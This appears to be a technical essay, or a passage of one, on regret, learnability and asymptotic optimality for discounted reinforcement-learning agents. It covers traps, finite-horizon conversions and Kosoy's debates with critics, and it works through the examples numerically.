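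The argument is much weaker for the agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps. Its delay is fixed, so its regret vanishes as γ approaches one, and it satisfies both definitions. But at γ = 0.999 it loses 99.995% of the attainable value and behaves exactly like the agent that wastes ten horizons. The two agents differ only in how they would behave at higher γ, so the distinction doesn't help someone whose agent has a horizon of 1,000 steps.

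Leike objects that asymptotic notions of optimality ignore any finite number of steps, so "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy". In a forgiving environment, vanishing regret as γ approaches one ignores them too. Taking the limit in γ improves what the guarantee counts, but doesn't determine when the guarantee begins. Kosoy wants an agent that does well in its first horizon, which requires that horizon to be long compared with the time the agent needs to learn.

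Asymptotic optimality in time can also be the more demanding condition. Suppose that the left lever has a loss of 0.1 at every step, while the right lever always has a loss of 0 in one environment and always has a loss of 1 in another. Let the prior give a weight of only 0.001 to the environment with the good right lever. Trying that lever once costs an extra 0.9 if it is bad, and saves 0.1 per step over the whole horizon h if it is good. A Bayes-optimal bird therefore tries it only if

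0.001 × 0.1 × h > 0.999 × 0.9,

which requires a horizon of about 9,000 steps. With a horizon of 1,000, the bird stays with the left lever, learns nothing new and so never changes its mind. If the right lever is in fact good, its shortfall remains at 0.1 forever, and the bird is not even weakly optimal.

The family of Bayes-optimal policies still learns this pair of environments in Kosoy's sense. Once the horizon is long enough, the bird tries the right lever at once, and its regret is 0 in one environment and 0.9(1−γ) in the other. Kosoy's definition allows an impatient agent to leave a question unanswered if finding the answer would lose more reward than it is expected to gain, provided that sufficiently patient agents find out, whereas asymptotic optimality in time requires the agent to find out at every γ.

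Leike reports Laurent Orseau's result that Bayes-optimal agents are not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring. A growing horizon can remove the problem. Marcus Hutter proved that Bayes-optimal agents are strongly optimal in Markov decision processes with finitely many states where the agent can always return to every state, if their horizon grows without limit.

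### What asymptotic optimality makes an agent risk

An agent that must answer every question has to keep testing dangerous actions too. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones. If the agent's actual environment offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum, then for any event, with probability one, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

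An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary power to act to become unable to harm itself.

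The reason is similar to the trick with "up" and "down". However often a dangerous plan has turned out badly, some computable environment agrees with the whole history so far but gives near-maximal reward for following the plan from now on. To be optimal in that environment as well, the agent has to keep trying the plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance that it is destroyed is 63% within 100 attempts and 99.3% within 500. The no-heaven assumption matters because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing better to look for. Cohen and colleagues say that even without this assumption, the result holds for every asymptotically optimal agent known when they wrote.

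Kosoy's correspondent raised a similar worry in the comments on the 2018 agenda. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial. If it draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it, as Leike and colleagues' agent does, it has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, because the agent's initial, peaceful policy would lose value fastest if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy offered this as a conjecture and only suggested how one might formalise it.

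The theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't carry over to Kosoy's kind of learnability, which is impossible for the class of all computable environments. In a smaller, learnable class, an agent with a fixed γ may stop exploring, like the bird that never tries the right lever. Cohen and colleagues keep the broad class and seek a weaker guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers more often when it expects to learn more from it. This guarantee is also asymptotic in time. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

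## From a discounted regret bound to a statement about finitely many steps

Doing well within the first horizon means losing little over a fixed number of steps. Discounted regret doesn't measure this directly, because it is a weighted sum over infinitely many steps. For environments as simple as the three levers, short calculations lead from either quantity to the other.

### From total regret to discounted regret

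Let R(T) be the expected extra loss over the first T steps relative to a comparator with the same expected loss at every step, such as a bird that always uses the best lever. Summation by parts, which gave an inequality for general environments, now gives an equality:

Reg(π, e, γ) = (1−γ)² Σ γ^(T−1) R(T), with the sum running over T = 1, 2, 3, …

(1−γ)γ^(T−1) is the probability that a lifetime lasts exactly T steps if it ends with probability 1−γ at each step. Discounted regret is therefore the expected total regret over this random lifetime, divided by the mean lifetime.

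Now suppose that R(T) ≤ C·T^a for every T, with a between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

Reg(π, e, γ) ≤ about C·Γ(1+a)·(1−γ)^(1−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Γ(1+a) lies between 0.88 and 1 for these values of a, so it hardly matters. With a = 1/2, C = 1 and γ = 0.9999, the bound is 0.886 × 0.01, or 0.0089. Dropping the gamma function makes the inequality exact: T^a is concave, so its average over random lifetimes is at most its value at the mean lifetime. The exact bound is 0.01, which is also the bound on average regret over 10,000 steps.

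The formula applies only if a single policy satisfies the bound at every T. Many algorithms satisfy it only at a horizon that the designer sets beforehand. Suppose the designer sets it to six effective horizons, or 60,000 steps, and assumes maximal regret at every later step. The first 60,000 steps contribute at most √60000/10000 = 0.0245 to the discounted regret, and the later steps contribute at most e^(−6), or 0.0025. Together these bounds give 0.027, about three times the earlier figure.

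Outside bandits (environments like the levers, where the current action alone determines the probabilities), theorists often use the best long-run average loss as the comparator. The best discounted loss can be lower. For example, if every policy has zero loss for ten steps and 0.1 afterwards, the long-run average is 0.1, but the discounted loss at γ = 0.999 is 0.099, and the conversion must add the difference of 0.001. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) approximates an average-reward problem by a discounted one, relying on such differences being small when γ is near one.

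### From discounted regret to the first horizon

For the other direction, let δ(t) be the expected extra loss at step t, and suppose that it is never negative. This holds for the levers, because no action is better than the best lever at any step. Write h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) and ε for the discounted regret. Each of the first h steps has a discount weight of at least γ^(h−1), so

ε = (1−γ) Σ γ^t δ(t) ≥ γ^(h−1) × (average of δ over the first h steps).

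Since γ^(h−1) = (1−1/h)^(h−1) is at least 1/e, the average regret over the first h steps is at most e·ε, or about 2.7ε. The same argument works for other numbers of steps, but the bound is tightest at h steps.

| Steps considered | Bound on average regret | With ε = 0.0089 |
|---|---|---|
| h/10 | 11ε | 0.098 |
| h/2 | 3.3ε | 0.029 |
| h | 2.7ε | 0.024 |
| 2h | 3.7ε | 0.033 |
| 5h | 30ε | 0.26 |

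A discounted regret bound doesn't rule out regret concentrated in a short period at the start, or mistakes late in a long period, because the discount gives late mistakes too little weight. Converting a bound for finitely many steps to a discounted one and back also loosens it. A regret bound of √T limits average regret over 10,000 steps to 0.01, but after conversion to a discounted bound with γ = 0.9999 and back, the limit is 0.024.

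For levers, then, low discounted regret is nearly the same requirement as low average regret over a known horizon of a few times 1/(1−γ) steps.

### When the best policy pays first

Extra losses can be negative when an agent has to accept a higher loss now to get a lower one later. Liu and Su (2021), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, describe two regions joined by a chain of N states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in the first region and between 2 and 3 in the second, and every state in the chain has a reward of −1. If these rewards are rescaled to losses between 0 and 1, the lowest loss per step is 0.5 in the first region and 0 in the second, and each step in the chain has a loss of 1.

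Suppose a bird has a loss of 0.5 per step at a mediocre feeder, 1 per step in flight, and 0 at a perfect feeder 600 steps' flight away. At γ = 0.999, staying has a normalised discounted loss of 0.5 and flying has a loss of 1 − 0.999^600, or about 0.451. Flying is therefore the best policy, and its discounted regret ε is zero. But over the first 1,000 steps, flying has a total loss of 600, while staying has a total loss of 500. The flying bird's average regret against the best plan for 1,000 steps is 0.1, although e·ε is zero.

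The derivation fails because it gives every step the smallest weight in the period, which yields a valid lower bound only if no terms are negative. Compared with staying, flying is worse by 0.5 per step for 600 steps and then better by 0.5 per step forever, and most of that gain comes after step 1,000.

A correction restores the argument. At each step, compare the agent's action with the best one available, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The resulting losses of value are never negative, and their discounted sum is the regret, so those in the first h steps add up to at most e·ε. The remaining error depends on how much the agent's prospects can change. Let D be the largest difference, at this γ, between the best normalised losses attainable from any two histories. Working through the sums gives

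average regret over the first h steps ≤ e·ε + 2D.

In the lever example, every history leaves the same prospects, so D = 0. In the corridor with food ten steps away, D is about 0.01 at a horizon of 1,000. For the flying bird, D is 0.451, and the bound still holds but is almost useless. In the Heaven-and-Hell pair, D is 1.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar quantity to measure the loss from a non-fatal error. This quantity is the greatest rate at which the best attainable value changes with γ, over all states and all discounts above the current one. Multiplying it by 1−γ gives an approximate bound on the normalised value lost. For the flight, the rate is 600, so the bound is 0.6 at a horizon of 1,000 steps and 0.0006 at a million.

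### Sharp cut-offs and random lifetimes

In a reply to a reader who had the usual undiscounted regret in mind, Kosoy named two differences between that setting and the discounted one. The policy may depend on the horizon, and geometric discounting replaces a sharp cut-off after t steps. Kosoy called the second difference "entirely inessential" because the theorems work about the same either way.

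The flying bird example fits this remark in the limit. The flight is worthwhile at effective horizons above about 866 steps with discounting, and above 1,200 with a sharp cut-off. Between these figures the two criteria recommend opposite behaviour, so a designer whose agent has a horizon of 1,000 steps can't ignore the difference. At all longer horizons than 1,200 steps, the criteria agree.

A random lifetime makes the correspondence exact. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that faces a series of episodes, such as visits to a website, without knowing how long each will last. If the reward at step k is weighted by the probability that the episode lasts at least k steps, the expected discounted reward equals the expected undiscounted reward over the episode. The weights are geometric when an episode has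 the same chance of ending after each step it reaches. Other distributions of episode length give other discounts, such as k^(−p) with p above 1.

Regret is then also the same, provided that the comparator doesn't know the episode's length either. Mandal and colleagues define regret against a policy chosen for each actual length, and state inequalities in both directions. With that comparator, one of the inequalities fails for the flying bird. A bird that knew its lifetime would fly only if it had more than 1,200 steps to live, and its normalised loss would be 0.5(1−0.999^1200), or 0.35. The best bird without this knowledge has a loss of 0.45, so its discounted regret is zero but its regret against the informed bird is 0.10.

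Their experiments suggest that replacing a random length with a fixed one can increase regret at short horizons. In a small grid world with 100 episodes, their algorithm used the distribution of lengths, while variants of an existing algorithm assumed fixed lengths of 10, 20 or 30 steps. At γ = 0.95, where the mean length is 20, every variant had higher regret than their algorithm, including those that assumed 20 steps. With polynomial discounts, their algorithm only matched the best variant.

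### What the limit promises at a given γ

All these conversions require a numerical bound on the regret. Learnability alone doesn't provide one, because the threshold γ₀ in its definition may lie anywhere below 1. As with the earlier replacement by "always use Lever 3", a learnable class stays learnable if we replace π_γ with the worst policy for every γ below 0.999999. Learnability is therefore compatible with any behaviour at horizons below a million steps.

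Unlearnability doesn't imply large regret at a particular γ either. Suppose the irreversible choice in the Heaven-and-Hell pair comes at step one million instead of at the start. The pair is still unlearnable, but at γ = 0.999 everything after that step has a weight of about e^(−1000), so an agent can have practically no regret in either environment.

A rate with an unspecified constant has the same weakness. Suppose a theorem says that regret is at most C(1−γ)^(1/4) for some C. If we replace the policies for γ below 0.999999, the theorem still holds with C at least 31.7, because the bound then exceeds 1 at every γ where the policies changed. The usual definition of learnability for bandits is weak in the same way. In *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, a class is no-regret learnable if one sublinear function R(T) bounds the regret for every member and every T. The bound is uniform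 over the class, but R(T) may equal T for the first million steps.

Kosoy's 2019 theorem comes much closer to a finite-time guarantee. It covers N candidate environments with A actions and the same kind of advisor as in 2017, who takes a long-term optimal action with probability above q. Let τ be the average over the candidates of the rate that measures the cost of non-fatal errors. In each environment,

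regret < C·Ξ·(1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = (N⁶ · ln N · (1/q + A) · (τ + 1))^(1/4).

The theorem requires γ to exceed an explicit threshold and to be high enough that the actions optimal for all sufficiently patient agents are already optimal at that γ. For the flying bird, the second condition means a horizon above 866 steps.

Only C has no stated value, though it is the same for every class. Ξ is always above 3, so if C were 11, the bound would allow even the worst possible policies at every horizon below a million. *Dimensional regret without resets*, which treats more general classes of transition rules, also states only that some constant exists. To get a guarantee for a particular agent, someone has to work out the constant from the proof.

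Even a favourable constant might not help much. If C were 1, with two candidates, three actions, q = 0.1 and τ = 10, the bound would fall below 1, the largest regret possible, at a horizon of about 6,300 steps. It would reach 0.05 at about a billion steps, or 116,000 years with one decision an hour. With 20 candidates, it would exceed 1 up to a horizon of 27 billion steps. Such a bound would logically be a finite-time guarantee, since one could substitute the agent's own γ and calculate a number, but that number might not be small enough to be useful.

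### Kosoy's defence of asymptotic results

In a discussion of traps, Kosoy treated the limit as a starting point and compared it with time complexity, where theorists usually begin with an algorithm's asymptotic running time even though particular inputs of finite size are what ultimately matter. Kosoy added that the concept of a trap becomes fuzzy for a fixed γ, because losing "long-term value" must then mean losing a substantial fraction of the discounted value.

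The comparison with running times fits a regret bound with a rate better than it fits the bare limit. An order-n² running time specifies how the time grows, and for ordinary algorithms one can usually derive or measure the constant. A proof that regret vanishes, with no rate, is closer to a proof that a program halts on every input.

Kosoy gave a longer defence when critics attacked logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The method tests its probabilities against an ever longer list of betting strategies. One critic imagined a version that stopped adding strategies after some astronomically large number. This version would lose all the guarantees, yet its output would match the original's for longer than anyone could live. Another critic said that an asymptotic result is encouraging only if good finite results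 usually accompany it. An algorithm with running time n¹² is encouraging because it suggests that a practical one may exist. For logical induction, one cannot compute how long one must wait before the probabilities are accurate.

Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, and that the theorem is meant to prove that some method can have the desired properties at all. The speed of convergence also can't be uniform, because no learner can tell two models apart before the first step where they differ. Kosoy agreed that researchers should study rates of convergence but said that one paper can't cover everything. For a related forecasting method, Kosoy also gave a finite bound on something like the number of mistakes. This bound has the prior weight of the correct hypothesis in the denominator, like the bound on regret in terms of Bayesian regret.

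A critic compared logical induction with finding the root of an equation by trying all fractions in arbitrary order, which also converges. Kosoy answered that nobody doubts that some method converges for root-finding, whereas for forecasting this was a real discovery. This is a good defence of proving limit theorems. It can apply to learnability too, because some classes, such as the Heaven-and-Hell pair, are not learnable. But the proof that joins finite classes into a countable one is rather like trying all the fractions, because it gives no rate.

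In some areas, learning in the limit provably comes with a good rate. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) shows that inductive inference is possible exactly for countable unions of online learnable classes. For an online learnable class, regret grows at most like √T, up to logarithmic factors, at every T, even when no hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly. For other classes, progress can be arbitrarily slow. Kosoy's definition has no comparable theorem for general environments, so a designer with a fixed γ still needs a separate bound. Kosoy does not deny this in the replies.

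### Needing the horizon in advance

A policy family is useful only to someone who knows γ before the first step. For bandits, a simple method avoids the need for this kind of advance knowledge. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) describes the general form, which runs the algorithm for a guessed horizon and, if time remains, restarts it from scratch with a longer one.

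Suppose the algorithm has regret at most C√m when it knows that it has m steps. Run it in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps. If the agent stops after T steps during a block of length 2^k, then 2^k ≤ T, and the total regret is at most

C(1 + √2 + √4 + … + √(2^k)) ≤ 3.42·C·√T.

This holds at every T, so the first conversion formula applies. With C = 1 and γ = 0.9999, discounted regret is at most 0.030, only slightly above the 0.027 for the designer who knew γ and set the horizon to 60,000 steps. *DART* (2020) makes its own algorithm anytime in this way. It restates Besson and Kaufmann's theorem that geometrically growing blocks preserve, up to a constant factor, any bound of the form T^a(log T)^b with a between 0 and 1.

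Doubling is less suitable when regret grows only logarithmically. Twenty blocks cover the first million steps, and if each block's regret is the natural logarithm of its length, the total is 132. An algorithm given the horizon in advance would have a regret of 14. Squaring the guessed horizon each time instead of doubling it, so that the guesses are 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, reduces the total to at most about 44.

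The greater problem is that the environment doesn't reset when the algorithm restarts. Suppose the policy for horizon m falls into a trap with probability 1/√m and otherwise acts perfectly. Its regret is at most 1/√m, which vanishes as m grows. Now run these policies in blocks of 100, 200, 400, … steps. The first has a 10% chance of falling into the trap, and all the blocks together have a chance of about 30%. That chance doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more patient, so if the agent loses all reward after falling into the trap, regret approaches 0.30. Starting with a block of a million steps reduces this limit to about 0.003, but not to zero.

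Kosoy made the underlying point to the reader with undiscounted regret in mind. A single policy with a fixed chance p of entering a trap has total regret of at least about p·t after t steps. If the policy may depend on t, the chance can fall as t grows, and total regret can be sublinear in t. Doubling loses this advantage because its first blocks take risks that are acceptable only over a short horizon. Doubling fails for the ripening feeder for the same reason, because a bird that opens the feeder in an early block can't close it again.

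When mistakes can be repaired, restarting wastes few steps. In the ten-step corridor, each restart may leave the bird at the wrong end and waste ten steps, so twenty restarts in a million steps waste at most 200. For sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues need to assume recoverability, which excludes cases where early errors have lasting effects. Mandal and colleagues also use blocks of doubling length, to estimate an unknown distribution of episode lengths. For geometric discounting, they get the same regret bound as with a known distribution, up to logarithmic factors. But their agent starts afresh in each episode, so a fatal mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

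An agent can also lengthen its horizon gradually without forgetting what it has learned. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) analyses an agent that isn't told how long it will run and raises its discount factor over time. In one example, the agent runs a service station where each customer pays a dollar. Fast service costs 50 cents per step, but slow service damages the station's reputation and reduces future arrivals. Two simpler agents that start with slow service never switch, while the agent with the rising discount factor eventually learns that fast service is more profitable.

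Their regret bounds depend on how long it takes to assess a policy. For each policy, they look for a number τ such that the average reward over any T steps differs from the long-run average by at most τ/T, regardless of what happened before. In the corridor, τ is about ten for a bird that always goes to the food. If an earlier mistake can lead to permanent hell, no finite τ exists for a policy that otherwise stays in heaven. Gradual lengthening therefore doesn't solve the problem of traps either.

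Lengthening the horizon also changes what the agent is optimising. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows that the average reward so far and the discounted future reward approach the same limit, if both limits exist. When the horizon grows in proportion to time, either limit exists if the other does. When it grows more slowly or stays fixed, the average reward has a limit if the discounted reward does, but the converse can fail.

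### Keeping γ fixed while time grows

Liu and Su's γ-regret uses discounting for an agent that runs for T steps without resets. Written in terms of losses, it is

γ-regret(T) = Σ (loss at step t − best normalised loss attainable from the state at step t), with the sum running over t = 0, …, T−1.

For a fixed discount γ, a good algorithm keeps its γ-regret sublinear in the number of steps T. If γ approaches one while T stays fixed, γ-regret becomes the usual regret against the best long-run average. Liu and Su object to that comparator for short lives. A bird with fewer than N steps to live should never start an N-step flight, yet the comparator includes the rewards at the destination. A lower γ gives a less demanding comparator.

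This measure is closer to asymptotic optimality in time than to Kosoy's regret, because it starts again from whatever state the agent has reached. A wrong first move in the Heaven-and-Hell pair therefore adds 1 to γ-regret and nothing afterwards. An optimal policy can also accumulate γ-regret. At γ = 0.999, the bird that makes the 600-step flight has zero regret in Kosoy's sense, but its γ-regret grows to about 451 during the flight and then stays there.

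Liu and Su state their constants, so their upper bound is a genuine finite-time guarantee. For S states and A actions, expected γ-regret after T steps is at most

14√(SAT·ln(π²SAT³))/(1−γ)^(3/2) + (2SA+5)/(1−γ).

With two states, three actions and an effective horizon of 100 steps, this bound falls below T, the largest γ-regret possible, only after about 94 billion steps. Follow-up work by He and colleagues improved the upper and lower bounds to match, up to logarithmic factors, at √(SAT)/(1−γ)^(1/2). Without those factors and with a constant of one, the improved bound would fall below T after 600 steps, so most of the 94 billion steps are due to the looseness of the earlier bound.

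Neither figure falls within the agent's first effective horizon. At T = 1/(1−γ), the second term of Liu and Su's bound alone is at least seven times T, for any number of states and actions. Their bound can therefore be useful to an agent that lives through many effective horizons, but an agent that lives through only one needs a bound on the losses that Kosoy's regret measures.

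## Traps, and environments whose time scale grows with the horizon

A useful bound on regret can exist only if the class is learnable, and traps are the usual reason why a class is not. In the Heaven-and-Hell pair, every first action is a trap in one of the two environments. A larger class can be unlearnable even when every pair of its members is learnable. Suppose there are three levers and three environments, and in each environment a different lever leads to hell while the other two lead to heaven. Any two of these environments share a safe lever, so each pair is learnable. In the class of all three, the agent's regret in an environment is the probability that it first pulls that environment's bad lever. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one regret is 1/3 or more at every γ. A countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are, but checking only the pairs is not enough.

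### Traps in the limit and at a fixed γ

Whether an action is a trap depends on what the agent can still achieve afterwards. Let the damage from an action at γ be the amount by which it raises the lowest normalised loss attainable from that point. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If there are finitely many states and actions, the damage from each action has a limit as γ approaches one. In the 2019 paper on delegation, Kosoy calls an action safe if this limit is zero, and any other action enters a trap. The 2017 post describes such actions as losing value "to zeroth order in the interest rate", which is 1−γ. The damage from a repairable mistake is roughly proportional to 1−γ, while the damage from a trap includes a constant part that remains as 1−γ goes to zero.

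The definition sets no minimum size for a trap. An action with a 1% chance of leading to hell, and no other effect, is a trap that raises the expected loss by 0.01. At a fixed γ, such an action may matter much less than one that counts as safe under the definition. The table compares three actions available to a bird that could otherwise have a loss of 0 forever.

| Effect of the action | Trap in the limit? | Cost at a horizon of 1,000 | At 100,000 | At 10 million |
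|---|---|---|---|---|
| No food for 600 steps, then as before | No | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |
| Loss rises by 0.01 forever | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No food from step 100,000 onwards | Yes | Practically 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

The permanent famine is a trap and the 600-step fast is not, but a bird with a horizon of 1,000 steps should avoid the fast and can ignore the famine. The fast becomes a smaller loss than the famine's permanent loss of 0.01 only at horizons above about 60,000 steps. This is why Kosoy calls the concept of a trap "fuzzy" at a fixed γ. We can say how large a loss an action causes, but how large it must be to count as "substantial" is a matter of choice.

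Another oddity of the limit is that inevitable ruin doesn't count as a trap. A reader of the 2018 agenda objected that learnability excludes every environment that obeys the second law of thermodynamics, since an agent there can't return from a high-entropy state to a low-entropy one. Kosoy answered that a trap is an action that loses value, not a state the agent can't leave. If the heat death of the universe comes whatever the agent does, no action is worse than any other in the long run.

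If we change the Heaven-and-Hell pair so that heaven closes after a billion steps and the loss is 1 forever after, a wrong first move causes a regret of 1−γ^1000000000. That is practically 1 at a horizon of a million steps, 0.63 at a billion and 0.001 at a trillion. The regret tends to zero, so the pair is now learnable, and every family of policies learns it, including one that always goes straight to hell. Kosoy accepts that the definition is not very useful in such a case and says that one has to analyse a fixed γ instead.

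### Classes without traps

Bandits contain no traps because an action affects only the observation that follows it. Every class of bandits is learnable. An agent can usually play the action with the lowest average loss so far and try the others at a frequency that falls towards zero but never reaches it. Its averages become accurate, and the trials take up a vanishing share of the steps.

Communicating environments form a wider group. They have finitely many states, and for any two states, some policy eventually takes the agent from the first to the second with probability one. The agent doesn't have to observe the state directly. Any class of such environments is learnable, because the agent can undo every mistake in a time that doesn't depend on γ. If it can get from any state to any other in d steps on average, a single mistake adds at most about d(1−γ) to the regret.

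The bound weakens as d grows. Suppose the bird starts at a fork between a good room, where its loss is 0, and a bad room, where its loss is 1. It can leave the good room at any time, but the door of the bad room opens with probability 1/n at each step. At a horizon of h steps, a wrong turn raises the bird's discounted average loss by about n/(n+h). With n = 1,000, that is 0.5 at a horizon of 1,000 steps and 0.001 at a million.

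Now let the class contain two environments for every n, one with the good room on the left and one with it on the right. All of them are communicating, and the class is countable and learnable. But at any γ, some members have n so large that the bird would almost certainly spend its whole horizon behind the door. Those members are practically the Heaven-and-Hell pair again, so no policy can keep its worst regret over the class below 1/2. The class is therefore learnable pointwise but not uniformly.

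### A stove that turns things to gold

The difficulty is worse if an environment's time scale changes with γ. David Matolcsi encountered this problem in his work on infra-Bayesianism while trying to make an agent stop touching a hot stove. A natural hypothesis is that the stove always burns, while the agent's average loss from everything else is at most c. The hypothesis must specify the period over which the loss is averaged. An environment with ever longer runs of good and bad luck refutes a hypothesis that uses 100 steps, while averaging over the agent's whole discounted life makes the hypothesis depend on γ.

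Matolcsi illustrates such hypotheses with a stove that burns the agent 1/(2(1−γ)) times, or for half its effective horizon, and from then on turns things to gold. The agent can test this hypothesis only by getting burned for half its horizon.

Suppose the loss is 1/2 when the agent leaves the stove alone, 1 when the stove burns it and 0 when it gets gold. The two hypotheses are the golden stove and a plain one that always burns. The first half-horizon has weight 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 0.393.

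- If the stove is plain, a full test raises the loss from 1/2 to 1 for that period and costs 0.197.
- If the stove is golden, an agent that begins at once has a loss of 0.393. One that never touches the stove has a loss of 0.5, so its regret is 0.107.

The two stoves look the same until the last burn, so the agent has to decide without evidence whether to carry out the test. If it does so with probability x, its regret is 0.197x with the plain stove and 0.107(1−x) with the golden one. The worst-case regret is lowest at x = 0.35, where it is about 0.07 with either stove. Postponing the test doesn't help, because discounting then shrinks the harm from the burns and the value of the gold in the same proportion. Spreading out the burns doesn't help either, because the agent needs just as many and any gold comes later. So however close γ is to one, the agent's regret is at least about 0.07 with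 at least one of the stoves.

Matolcsi concludes that hypotheses must not mention γ, because learnability breaks down if they do. But Kosoy has also defined learnability for hypotheses that change with the horizon, to cover environments containing other agents whose horizons also grow. The definition still makes sense for such hypotheses, but a class of them can be unlearnable without containing a trap in any ordinary sense.

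If the stove instead needs exactly 10,000 burns, the pair is learnable. Fully testing the plain stove adds 0.005 to regret at a horizon of a million steps, and less at longer horizons. But at a horizon of 20,000 steps, an agent faces the same choice whether the stove needs 10,000 burns or half the horizon, and its regret is at least 0.07 in one of the two environments.

The same calculation works for any number of burns. If the test takes a fraction f of the horizon, that period has weight c = 1 − e^(−f), and the lowest possible worst-case regret is c(1/2 − c)/(1 − c), as long as the gold is worth waiting for.

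| Length of the test as a share of the horizon | Lowest possible worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.043 |
| 35% | 0.086 |
| 50% | 0.069 |
| 70% or more | 0 |

Short tests cause little regret. Tests longer than about 69% of the horizon cause none, because even an agent that knew the stove was golden would leave it alone. Substantial regret comes from tests that take between a few per cent and two thirds of the horizon.

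For someone with one agent, this range is more informative than the limit. The hourly industrial process had an effective horizon of 56 years. Suppose a new coating costs more than the old one for half that time, 28 years, and then either pays off or does not. If the figures are like those of the stove, no learning algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.07, even though the coating's time scale is a fixed number of years and the class is learnable. The only options are to use knowledge from elsewhere, such as from plants that have already used the coating, or to accept the regret.

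### False promises at every time scale

An environment can have time scales that grow with the horizon even if its definition doesn't depend on γ. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent chooses at each step between X, with a loss of 0, and Y, with a loss of 1. A signal then adds a further loss of 10 or 0. The agent's actions don't affect the signals, so it should always play X. But the signals repeatedly spell out a promise in Morse code that if the agent plays Y until step 1,000, it will get 1,000 steps without the extra loss. When the promise proves false, the signals spell out a larger one for step 10,000, and so on.

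Suppose that the agent's prior gives a good deal of weight to hypotheses on which one of these promises is true, and that its other hypotheses make the messages very unlikely. After reading a promise many times, it believes it with a probability of at least 1/2. Playing Y at step t costs 1 now and, if the promise is true, saves 10 about 9t steps later. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore complies as long as

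1/2 × 10 × γ^(9t) > 1,

which holds up to t ≈ (ln 5)/9 × h, or 18% of its horizon h. An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps gives up after about 180 of them, and one with a horizon of a million after about 180,000. In either case the wasted steps carry 16% of the discount weight.

No hypothesis in this class is a trap, because each promise concerns a fixed number of steps. The class is learnable, but the regret guarantee does not apply to the environment where the promises are repeatedly false, because that environment is not in the class.

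Adding that environment to the class restores the guarantee. Suppose it has a prior weight of 0.01 and the nth promise is true with a prior weight of 0.99/2^n. The agent complies only if it gives the current promise a probability above 1/10, and from the tenth promise on, the prior weights are too small for that. It therefore complies with at most nine promises, and its regret vanishes as γ approaches one. Convergence is slow, though, because the ninth promise runs until step 100 billion, so agents with much shorter horizons still lose a similar share of their lives.

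Matolcsi admits that the prior is contrived. An agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses might not be fooled, because a message that means the opposite of what it promises is about as simple as a truthful one. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved a related result in 2011 for Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 0, the predictor eventually predicts those bits with confidence, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. That result covers only prediction, where the agent's actions have no effect, and Matolcsi is unsure whether it extends to an agent that might sacrifice something now for a large reward later.

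### Decisions for a whole civilisation

Some decisions cannot be repeated, and their consequences last as long as anyone plans for. In the comments on the 2018 agenda, Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, argued that asymptotic optimality suits bounded optimisation problems but cannot apply to steering a civilisation. Kosoy had recast the Heaven-and-Hell pair as a panel with two buttons and asked what assumption would rule out one of the two environments. Taylor answered that neither should be ruled out, and that the designer should give up the demand for asymptotic optimality and build something more like AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee for each environment. Taylor granted that the right prior is hard to specify and thought that learning theory might help to choose it, but did not expect the theory to yield an algorithm one would trust with big decisions.

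Kosoy agreed that one could drop regret bounds and ask only for algorithms that come close to Bayes-optimality, but thought this was the wrong approach for two reasons. First, approximate Bayes-optimality seems computationally feasible for some learnable classes, for instance by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the current beliefs, but seems infeasible in general. Kosoy had no proof of this. Second, a theory of intelligence should explain why evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment, and why intelligent animals outcompete those that rely on instinct. Kosoy argued that this is easier to understand if intelligence works in most environments than if it works only on average over a prior. Taylor replied that evolution can try many priors and keep one that suits the world.

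Kosoy objects that relying on a prior alone leads to what the comments call "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose an agent has a loss of 0.1 per step and gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that lifting its left arm leads to hell, where the loss is 1 per step. If lifting the arm would otherwise reduce its loss by 0.005 per step forever, the expected increase in loss is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 per step and the expected reduction is 0.99 × 0.005, or about 0.005. So the agent never lifts its arm and never learns that doing so is safe. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the increase and the reduction would both last forever. Kosoy thinks that some optimism is part of rationality and has a good record. Early experimenters with electricity and magnetism did not know enough physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world, and had few other ways to find out.

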